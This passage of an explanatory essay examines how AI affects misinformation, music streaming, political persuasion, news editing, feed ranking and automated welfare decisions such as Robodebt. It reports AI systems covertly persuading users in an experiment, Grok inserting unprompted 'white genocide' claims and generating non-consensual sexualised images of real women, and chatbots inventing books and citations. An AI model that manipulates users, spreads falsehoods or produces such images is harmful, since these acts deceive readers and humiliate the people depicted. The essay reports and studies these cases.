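The cost comparison applies to one fake at a time. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a campaign that wants a single video. But a campaign that wanted a different recording for each of 1,000 towns would pay $300,000 at $300 apiece, and only $1,000 if each cost as little as the Biden audio. Nobody on the list seems to have needed AI, but that is weak evidence about operations that only AI would make affordable.

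The list also doesn't show how the fakes affected people who already agreed with them. The political scientist Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. When a partisan shares a degrading fake of the other side's candidate, it may make both sides angrier even if it changes no votes.

### Half the uploads, a few per cent of the plays

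Music comes closer to a proper test, because supply has grown sharply and streaming services count every play. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3% of plays. Poor quality doesn't explain the difference, since 97% of people in a survey for Deezer couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one.

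Music streaming seems to strongly support the argument that demand limits synthetic content, because listeners have limited hours and already have more music than they can hear. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that Deezer plans to delete tracks that nobody has played for months.

But the comparison exaggerates how unpopular AI music is, because plays go mostly to established artists and older songs, and new human tracks by unknown artists rarely find an audience either. To isolate the effect of AI, Deezer would have to compare AI tracks with human tracks that unknown artists uploaded the same week.

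Deezer also limits how often AI tracks are played. Since 2025 it has detected and labelled them, and kept them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. Deezer listeners therefore find AI tracks mainly by searching for them or following a link. The company plans to let users remove these tracks from search results too.

People who switch to Deezer from other services give some idea of what happens without these rules. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of the more than 53,000 people who switched in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. The figure was 43% earlier in the year, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. Yet 74% of the streaming users in Deezer's survey thought they had no such tracks.

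The 57% counts anyone with even one AI-generated track, so it is compatible with AI making up a tiny share of what these people listen to. If each song in a library of 400 had a 0.2% chance of being AI-generated, about 55% of such libraries would contain at least one. The figure shows that listeners acquire AI music without looking for it. They wanted a song for a party or for studying, and software offered one that fitted. Demand for AI music as such may be close to zero while demand for pleasant background music is very large, and AI can meet that demand if platforms allow it.

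Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. But it would have little reason to understate how often people play these tracks.

### Plays without listeners

Most plays of AI tracks may not involve listeners. Deezer found that up to 85% of these plays were fraudulent in 2025. If that share still holds, genuine plays of AI music make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all plays on the service.

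Streaming services generally share out a pool of money according to how often each track is played. A fraudster uploads tracks, has bots play them and collects the royalties, which leaves less for real musicians. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but they might go unnoticed if spread across 10,000 songs. The scheme therefore needs many songs, and before AI somebody had to record them. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million by having bots play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

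Listeners' indifference can't stop this streaming fraud, because bots play the tracks. The fraud is limited by detection instead, and Deezer protects musicians by removing the fraudulent plays it finds from its royalty calculations.

### Chatbots that argue

Chatbots have turned out to be good at persuasion, though Simon and colleagues also expected little from AI because persuasion is difficult. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 British adults to take part in experiments using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate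 that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points.

Conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The forecast about tailoring has held up much better. Giving the models information about a participant made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. Telling a model to provide evidence worked best, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Some of that evidence was false. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims don't seem to explain the added persuasiveness, though, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more convincing.

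Newer models are even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared them with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that across nearly 20,000 conversations the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the experts did.

But people in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues note that participants stayed for nine minutes on average, although they could have left after two exchanges and still received their fee. That suggests they found the conversations interesting, but not that they would have started one without being paid. The researchers call people's willingness to start such conversations unpaid a critical bottleneck.

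### The price of an audience

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured what it would cost a political campaign to buy people's attention. In their survey experiment, a chatbot and a video by a human advocate each raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. They also spent $199.74 on social media advertisements inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind, each persuaded voter costs about $74. Paying people to take part lowered that cost to between $48 and $53.

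Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, more than the chatbot. That comparison assumes that chatbots would keep their full effect outside an experiment, while advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest estimate from any of the 12 experts they consulted. At the median expert's estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, roughly a tenth of the chatbot's cost.

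It would also be hard to find enough people to talk to the chatbot. When the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them said at least two things to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes.

Chatbots have since done better in this comparison because the models have improved. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots raised support for the same immigration policy by 20.3 points immediately afterwards, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. This helps a campaign only once people are talking to the chatbot. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general point that a message's total effect depends on both how many people it reaches and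 how much it persuades each of them.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The company behind a popular assistant doesn't need to buy an audience because its users come back every day. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the insertions were so clumsy, but a company could make its chatbot's insertions subtler.

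*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this in August and September 2026. The researchers built an assistant that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unbiased assistant throughout, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

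The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

Low exposure explains part of the tenfold difference. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the home screen, 40% of the people with the biased assistant never saw it mention basic income. Adjusting for this, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 on people who saw one of its arguments, which roughly halves the difference to about fivefold. The hidden arguments were much shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation, and their effect probably faded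 before the final survey.

Making the assistant pushier might make it more persuasive, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version struck people as slightly more biased, and they were less willing to keep using it or to recommend it. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. On the other hand, a company could train a model specifically to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. It could also influence what users read by controlling which sources the assistant picks.

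Chatbots had few chances to persuade voters in the midterm elections of November 2026. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, users asked whom to vote for. The data cover only one company's users, and the shares may have risen in the month or so that remained before election day. If they stayed close to this low, the audience was still the limiting factor, even though chatbots were by then more persuasive than professional canvassers.

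In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) revises his position along these lines. He now accepts that models have become very good at persuasion but thinks it may be harder to turn that ability into real-world influence. The 2023 forecast has therefore held up much more because of its argument about attention than because of its argument about quality.

### Images that nobody has to believe

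In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. Users could do this by replying to somebody's photo with one line of text, and Grok posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images that users made from scratch, so it doesn't show how many depicted real people without their consent.

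People already wanted to make such images. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic. Apps that simulate nudity had also existed for years, but a user had to find one, often pay for it, and then find somewhere to post the result. On X, the photo, the tool and the audience were all in the same place.

A small drop in effort can have a large effect when many people have a weak desire to do something. If, out of a million users, 100 would spend an evening making a synthetic image and 10,000 would type a sentence to get one, then a tool that only needs the sentence leads a hundred times as many people to make one, although nobody wants to more than before. By contrast, someone who enjoys false political stories could already read as many as they liked for free.

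Publicity was probably a cause too, along with lower effort. Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images from Grok over the next nine days, compared with about 300,000 in the nine days before. People learned from the publicity what the tool could do, and seeing others use it openly may have made it look acceptable. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced a block on such edits of real people a few days later. The harm had grown so quickly because of product decisions that the company could reverse.

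This is consistent with the forecasts about misinformation, since Simon and colleagues and Kapoor and Narayanan all named non-consensual images as a separate danger. But it shows why their argument doesn't extend to synthetic content in general. A false video of a candidate works only if voters watch and believe it, but a sexualised image can humiliate the woman in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. She can't protect herself by being sceptical or looking away.

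### Where cheap supply matters most

These cases suggest that cheaper production matters most where effort was the barrier and the victim doesn't have to be persuaded. Streaming fraud fits this pattern, because recording thousands of songs was the expensive part and the musicians who lose money never hear those songs. Political deepfakes mostly don't fit, because simple edits already worked and the audience still had to be willing to believe them.

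The rule also covers people whose job is to read whatever arrives. The volunteers who maintain curl, a program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data, used to pay rewards to anyone who reported a security flaw. Writing a plausible report once took skill, which kept the numbers down. With AI it took minutes, but an expert still had to spend time ruling out each bogus report. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. Limited demand doesn't protect maintainers, because they may miss a real flaw if they ignore a report the way readers ignore a dull article.

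Financial scams are a mixed case. A scammer has to persuade victims, but only a few out of a very large number, because each success pays for many failures. If one person in 10,000 sends $2,000, the scammer earns an average of 20 cents per attempt. At that rate, a phone call that costs a dollar of somebody's time loses 80 cents on average, while an AI-generated call that costs a cent makes 19 cents. AI can therefore make a previously unprofitable scam profitable, even though the public is no more gullible than before.

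The rule can also apply to politics when the aim is to hurt someone rather than win votes. A faked sexual image could drive a woman out of a campaign without changing any voter's mind. A count of deceptive election content would leave the image out if its makers labelled it as fake.

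## Do editors and audiences still determine what news people see?

People can ignore a false story, but they can only choose among the stories that reach them. Editors used to choose most of those stories. AI now does part of editors' work in newsrooms, and assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions about the news without an editor. Social networks use software called ranking algorithms to select and order the posts each user sees.

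### Control inside the newsroom

The communication researcher Felix Simon, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast about misinformation, interviewed 143 people at 34 leading publishers in the United States, Britain and Germany. In *Rationalisation of the news* (2025), he reports that publishers use AI at every stage, from finding stories and transcribing interviews to recommending articles and selling subscriptions. He concludes that AI mostly gives them new means to "existing ends", as the amplification thesis would predict. But he also argues that it moves some control from journalists to AI systems, and so to managers and the technology companies that supply the systems.

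This can happen without anyone ordering it. Interviewees told Simon that readers clicked on recommended articles 10 to 30% more often when AI helped to choose them than when editors chose alone. If a link picked by an editor gets 2,000 clicks, one picked with AI's help would get 2,200 to 2,600 from the same number of readers. An editor who prefers a report on pension law then has to justify losing 200 to 600 clicks. A manager can see that loss on a screen, but nobody has a figure for what readers gain from knowing about pensions. Simon uses the sociologist Max Weber's term "rationalisation" for this shift from relying on judgment to relying on what the organisation can calculate.

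Editors could still refuse. One interviewee described warning them that the story in second position was doing badly, and said it was then up to them to decide that this didn't matter. Simon could not measure how often editors refused, and he could not verify the click figures. He held 121 of the 143 interviews before 2023, so most concern tools older than today's assistants. The shift in control is therefore his interpretation of what people told him, and its size is unknown.

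Publishers' dependence on technology companies is easier to document. The Tow Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), an earlier report by Simon, finds that most publishers, especially small ones, buy AI from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft because building their own costs too much. Once a newsroom has organised its work around one supplier, switching is expensive, and the supplier can raise its prices or change the product. The report still expects the effects on journalism to depend largely on what publishers and their managers decide to do with AI. If so, people still decide how AI changes journalism, but reporters have less say than before.

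### Checking everything

Many publishers promise to keep a human in the loop. In *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, Simon argues that having a person check every output removes much of the speed that made AI attractive. He also expects journalists who are tired or short of time to approve whatever the AI produces. In a six-country survey he cites, only a third of people thought that journalists always or often check AI output.

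The time needed to check AI output depends on how much of it will be published. A British journalist told Simon that a rough machine translation is good enough to get the gist of a document, and that someone who speaks the language checks anything the paper will publish. If a reporter skims 200 foreign documents and quotes two, the translator has to check only those two. But if a publisher wants AI to write 200 articles, someone would have to check all of them, because they will all be published.

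### A summer reading list

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement that recommended novels that did not exist. One was *Tidewater*, which the list attributed to the real novelist Isabel Allende. Fortune (2025) reports that more than half of the books were fake.

At least three parties could have caught the mistake before publication:

- Marco Buscaglia, the writer, used AI for his research and did not check what it gave him.
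- King Features, a company that sells ready-made articles to newspapers, distributed the supplement. It later said that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem*.
- Nobody at the Sun-Times' owner reviewed the supplement. A spokesman told the news site 404 Media, in an interview quoted by Willison (2025), that it had not historically reviewed such inserts, mainly because they came from another newspaper publisher.

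Readers then spotted the fake titles and posted photos of the page online.

More than half of the titles were fake, so anyone who looked up three at random had less than a one-in-eight chance of finding that all three were real. Simon's objection about lost speed doesn't explain this failure, because three searches take only a few minutes. Staff shortages don't explain it either. The Sun-Times had recently lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts, but it hadn't been reviewing these inserts before that.

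A better explanation is that each party relied on somebody else. Suppose the writer, the distributor and the newspaper each independently catch 80% of invented books. Only 0.8% would then get through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each skips the check because it assumes another has done it, every invented book gets through.

Buscaglia told NPR that newspapers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate" (NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*). Before AI, this trust was fairly reasonable. A careless freelancer might get a plot wrong, but inventing a page of novels by famous authors took more work than looking up real ones. AI made the invented list easier to produce, and the newspapers kept their old procedures. Their trust had rarely led to this kind of error before, though an amplification theorist can say that AI magnified an existing bad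 habit.

A better model would probably have prevented the mistake too, since current assistants can look titles up, but it might not have prevented the errors in the rest of the supplement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that an article on hammocks cited journal references that 404 Media found to be fictitious or impossible to verify. Readers discovered the fake novels because they know Allende's books, but few of them would have looked up a paper about hammocks.

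### Summaries that no editor sees

The newspapers could have read the supplement before printing it, but publishers can't check their work when AI rewrites it on its way to the reader. In late 2024 Apple gave iPhones a feature that condensed several notifications from one app into a single line. That December, a summary under the BBC's name told users that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. He hadn't, and the BBC had never reported that he had. BBC editors controlled the headlines being summarized but couldn't check the summary before users saw it. They could only complain to Apple, which suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. Apple brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

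AI assistants do the same thing on a larger scale. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test them for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems, such as a missing source or one that didn't support the claim, 20% had significant problems with accuracy, and 14% lacked important context. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini answered with a crude joke from a satirical programme and presented it as reporting.

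An answer can be correct and still cite the wrong page, so the 45% figure doesn't mean that almost half of the answers were false. Gemini also raised the figure a lot, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30 to 37% for the other three assistants. The raters worked for broadcasters that compete with these assistants for an audience, and they didn't rate any other way of getting the news for comparison.

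The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures are for models that companies have since replaced.

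A newer test compared chatbots with search engines, which the EBU's did not. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. After Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, for instance, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it (Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot can therefore leave readers better informed than a list of links would, even with no editor involved.

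Propaganda with a clear factual answer is a fairly easy case, however. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgment, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. The EBU found a similar pattern. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

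Readers could do some of the checking that editors can't by opening the sources. But in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Publishers may still be blamed for the AI's errors, which would make them what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained mistakes.

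Most people still get most of their news from sources other than AI assistants. Ponsford (2026) reports in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* that the BBC remains dominant in Britain. But assistants can weaken editors without replacing them. The EBU notes that visits to the Financial Times from search engines fell by 25 to 30%, and publishers need those visits to sell the advertisements and subscriptions that pay for editors.

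### Ranking by engagement

On social networks, users choose some of what they see by following accounts. A ranking algorithm then orders the posts and often adds some from accounts they don't follow. Most platforms rank by engagement, meaning the software predicts how likely a user is to like, repost, reply to or linger on each post, and favours the posts with the highest predictions.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want what this method selects. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American Twitter users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all of these tweets in random order, without seeing which ones the algorithm had selected.

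The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards, by 0.17. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

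These ratings capture a reaction to one tweet at a time. They don't show whether months of such tweets change anyone's views.

### Switching the algorithm off

The largest test of lasting effects took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched a random group of users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

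Their feeds changed a great deal. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* reports that on Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. People also used both platforms less. Yet neither their political attitudes nor their hostility towards the other party changed detectably. A related experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months, and Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that it had no detectable effect on attitudes either.

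These results seem to support the view that algorithms mainly reflect their users. If people already have political views when they join a platform, reordering the posts they see shouldn't change those views much.

### Switching it on

Two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find shifts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

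Turning off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on political views, as on Facebook, but turning it on moved people in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and their feelings towards the other party did not change significantly.

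Gauthier and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed users more posts by conservative activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who started using it were more likely to follow conservative activists, and kept following them. Suppose a new user follows 50 accounts, then follows 10 activists the algorithm introduces. If researchers now switch the algorithm off, the user still receives posts from all 60 accounts. The user's views don't change, so the algorithm appears to have had no influence.

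The same could be true of the Facebook users, who had spent years with an algorithm before it was switched off. But the comparison on X is imperfect. Only about 1,200 people in the experiment had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, since X uses the algorithm by default. They may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they respond to new posts. The experiment also covered only one platform, under one owner, during one summer.

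### Changing one kind of post

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, kept X's algorithm but changed how often people saw hostile political posts, such as those expressing contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Their study, which *Science* published in 2025, involved 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find these posts in their feeds. For seven days, the extension moved the posts far down the feeds of one group and added extra ones to the feeds of another.

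Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw 91% fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than a control group, and those who saw 23% more were 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. The survey took place immediately after the week ended, so the change may have faded soon afterwards.

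One likely reason the Facebook study found no effect is that a chronological feed changes many things at once. It removed a lot of incivility but added a lot of untrustworthy content, and the two may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to affect hostility. Sample size can't explain why the Facebook study found no effect, because its sample was many times larger than theirs.

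Another possible reason, which Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, is that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation on Facebook around the election. The people who kept the algorithm therefore saw less misinformation than normal, which would make the algorithm look less harmful than it usually is.

### What people click and what they endorse

Whether algorithms give people what they want depends on what "want" means. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show by what they do, from stated preferences, which they report when asked. A man who argues with strangers about politics every night has a revealed preference for arguments, but he may sincerely say he wants to see fewer of them.

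In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of preference for 715 American users of X. They asked people how important values such as tradition, caring and security were to them, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They then correlated the two rankings of values (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is the exact reverse). Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). Among those posts, the ones the algorithm favoured tended slightly towards values people ranked lower (−0.15).

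Replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In a simplified version of this system, a user who likes 20 posts about gardening and angrily replies to one about immigration gives gardening 20 points and immigration 27. The algorithm then shows more posts about immigration, the user replies to some of those too, and immigration's lead grows. Epstein and colleagues have not shown that this loop causes the mismatch, and only about 65 of the 961 actions they analysed (6.8%) were replies.

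This ambiguity is a problem for the amplification thesis. The user in the example wants to read about gardening and to correct strangers on immigration. An algorithm that counts replies amplifies the second desire, while one that uses people's stated preferences amplifies the first. The thesis fits both outcomes, so it can't be used to predict which one a platform will produce. The outcome depends on the designer, as it does with Toyama's schoolchildren and their laptops.

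When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets by how much the user said they wanted to see them, anger and partisanship fell, but almost entirely because the new selection contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. It still contained about as many attacks on the user's opponents. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

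The algorithm may also influence people's stated preferences. Milli's and Epstein's teams both treat the accounts people deliberately follow as a sign of what they really want, but Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm changes which accounts people follow within seven weeks. Some of what people now endorse may therefore result from what they once clicked on, and comparing their endorsements with their clicks at a single moment will understate how much the algorithm has changed them.

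The company decides how much weight a reply gets, and users can't change it. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that moving hostile posts down would cost the company little, because they found no significant change in engagement, but their experiment was too small to settle this. People liked 4.15% of posts in the group with fewer hostile posts and 4.96% in the control group. That difference could be chance, but if it is real, likes fell by about a sixth, and a company that earns its money from ads would have a strong reason to leave the hostile posts where they were.

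## What happens when the human step is removed?

Ranking algorithms took over choices that editors used to make, and governments have given software some decisions that officials used to make. One of the best-documented cases is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2015 to 2019 pursued people for supposed welfare overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel ministers and officials to testify, published its report in July 2023.

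Robodebt was simple automation, not modern AI. Its software divided a person's yearly income by the number of fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The software was not trained on data, so an unpredictable model cannot explain its failures.

### Income averaging

In Australia, unemployment and student benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight. The tax office gave the welfare department, Human Services, only the total that each employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. When this total didn't match the person's fortnightly reports, the department could recalculate the benefit as if the person had earned the total in equal amounts each fortnight.

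In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A graduate claims it for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. On that income the benefit would have been $50 ($500 minus half of $900), so the calculation shows an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, and the department bills her for $5,850.

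Income averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings vary little. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't line up.

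### The checks that disappeared

Human Services had been comparing tax records with benefit claims for years, and Field notes in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that its use of algorithms was not new. The comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. An officer would contact the recipient and could require the employer to hand over pay records. In the graduate's case, those records would have shown that the job began after the benefit stopped. Officers sometimes used averages even then, but mostly as a last resort.

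From 2015 the department left recipients to find the evidence. Services Australia, as the department is now called, lists a manual stage followed by one called Online Compliance Intervention, which began in 2016. In the online stage, people got a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income on a website. If they didn't respond, the system applied the average. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Some people therefore needed payslips from jobs they had left five or six years earlier.

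Before the change, an officer had to establish a debt, but afterwards a debt arose unless the recipient disproved it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the department replaced a gate, the officer's decision, with a switch that the recipient was responsible for using.

Many recipients couldn't use the Robodebt system. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that didn't explain how a debt had arisen and, at times, gave no contact number. People often couldn't sort out the problem by phone or at an office either.

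Once officers no longer had to gather the evidence, the department went from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week in late 2016. The Australian Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The department pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. Witnesses at the inquiry included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them.

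In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. In 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

### Did the software only serve the ministers?

An amplification theorist can point out that ministers wanted savings before anyone built the website, and that staff were already applying averages by hand in the scheme's first year. Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, but the department went ahead without changing the law. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces a passage in which the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the missing legal basis, and remarks on how far public servants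 would go to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

The next government made the same accusation in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, saying that ministers ignored warnings from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years. The government had an interest in blaming its political opponents, but Holmes's findings largely support this accusation.

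However, ministers' motives can't explain the scale. At 20,000 cases a year, reaching 433,000 people would have taken more than 21 years, even if every case had ended in a debt. Under the old procedure, a minister with the same aim would have had to hire thousands of officers, whose wages would have reduced the savings.

Toyama's formula, which multiplies a tool by people's capacity and intent, has trouble explaining this result. If capacity means what skilled officers can do, removing them should have shrunk the scheme's effect, but the effect grew enormously. The officers had limited the scheme's speed, and their requests to employers had kept its errors down. Without them, the department pursued the same aim much faster and far less accurately.

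### Discretion moves into software

The Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis had described this kind of change in 2002, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. In a "street-level" office, an official meets people and decides each case. In a "screen-level" office, the official still handles cases, but does so by filling in computer forms that largely determine the result. In a "system-level" office, software handles the cases, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

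Bovens and Zouridis studied Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Their main point was that when caseworkers stop deciding, discretion moves to system designers and policy lawyers. A law never settles every detail, so someone still has to choose how to apply it, and in a system-level office the people who choose never see a claimant. In Robodebt, the designers had to decide what would happen when a person didn't answer a letter. They chose averaging for everybody who didn't answer. A caseworker might have phoned, tried a new address or dropped a weak case.

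A bad rule in software is hard for outsiders to notice because it makes every decision look normal for that office, whereas colleagues or an appeal court may spot a bad caseworker's run of strange decisions. But once someone has found the rule, the office can correct it for everyone at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of a thousand caseworkers.

System-level decisions can also work well. When a camera records a speeding car, a computer can look up the owner and issue a fine without an official. The camera has measured the relevant fact, the penalty is fixed, and the owner can appeal. Robodebt needed records of fortnightly earnings but didn't have them, and it removed the officers who used to obtain them. An office that wants to automate a decision should therefore first find out what its staff add to the file.

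### Slowness and conscience

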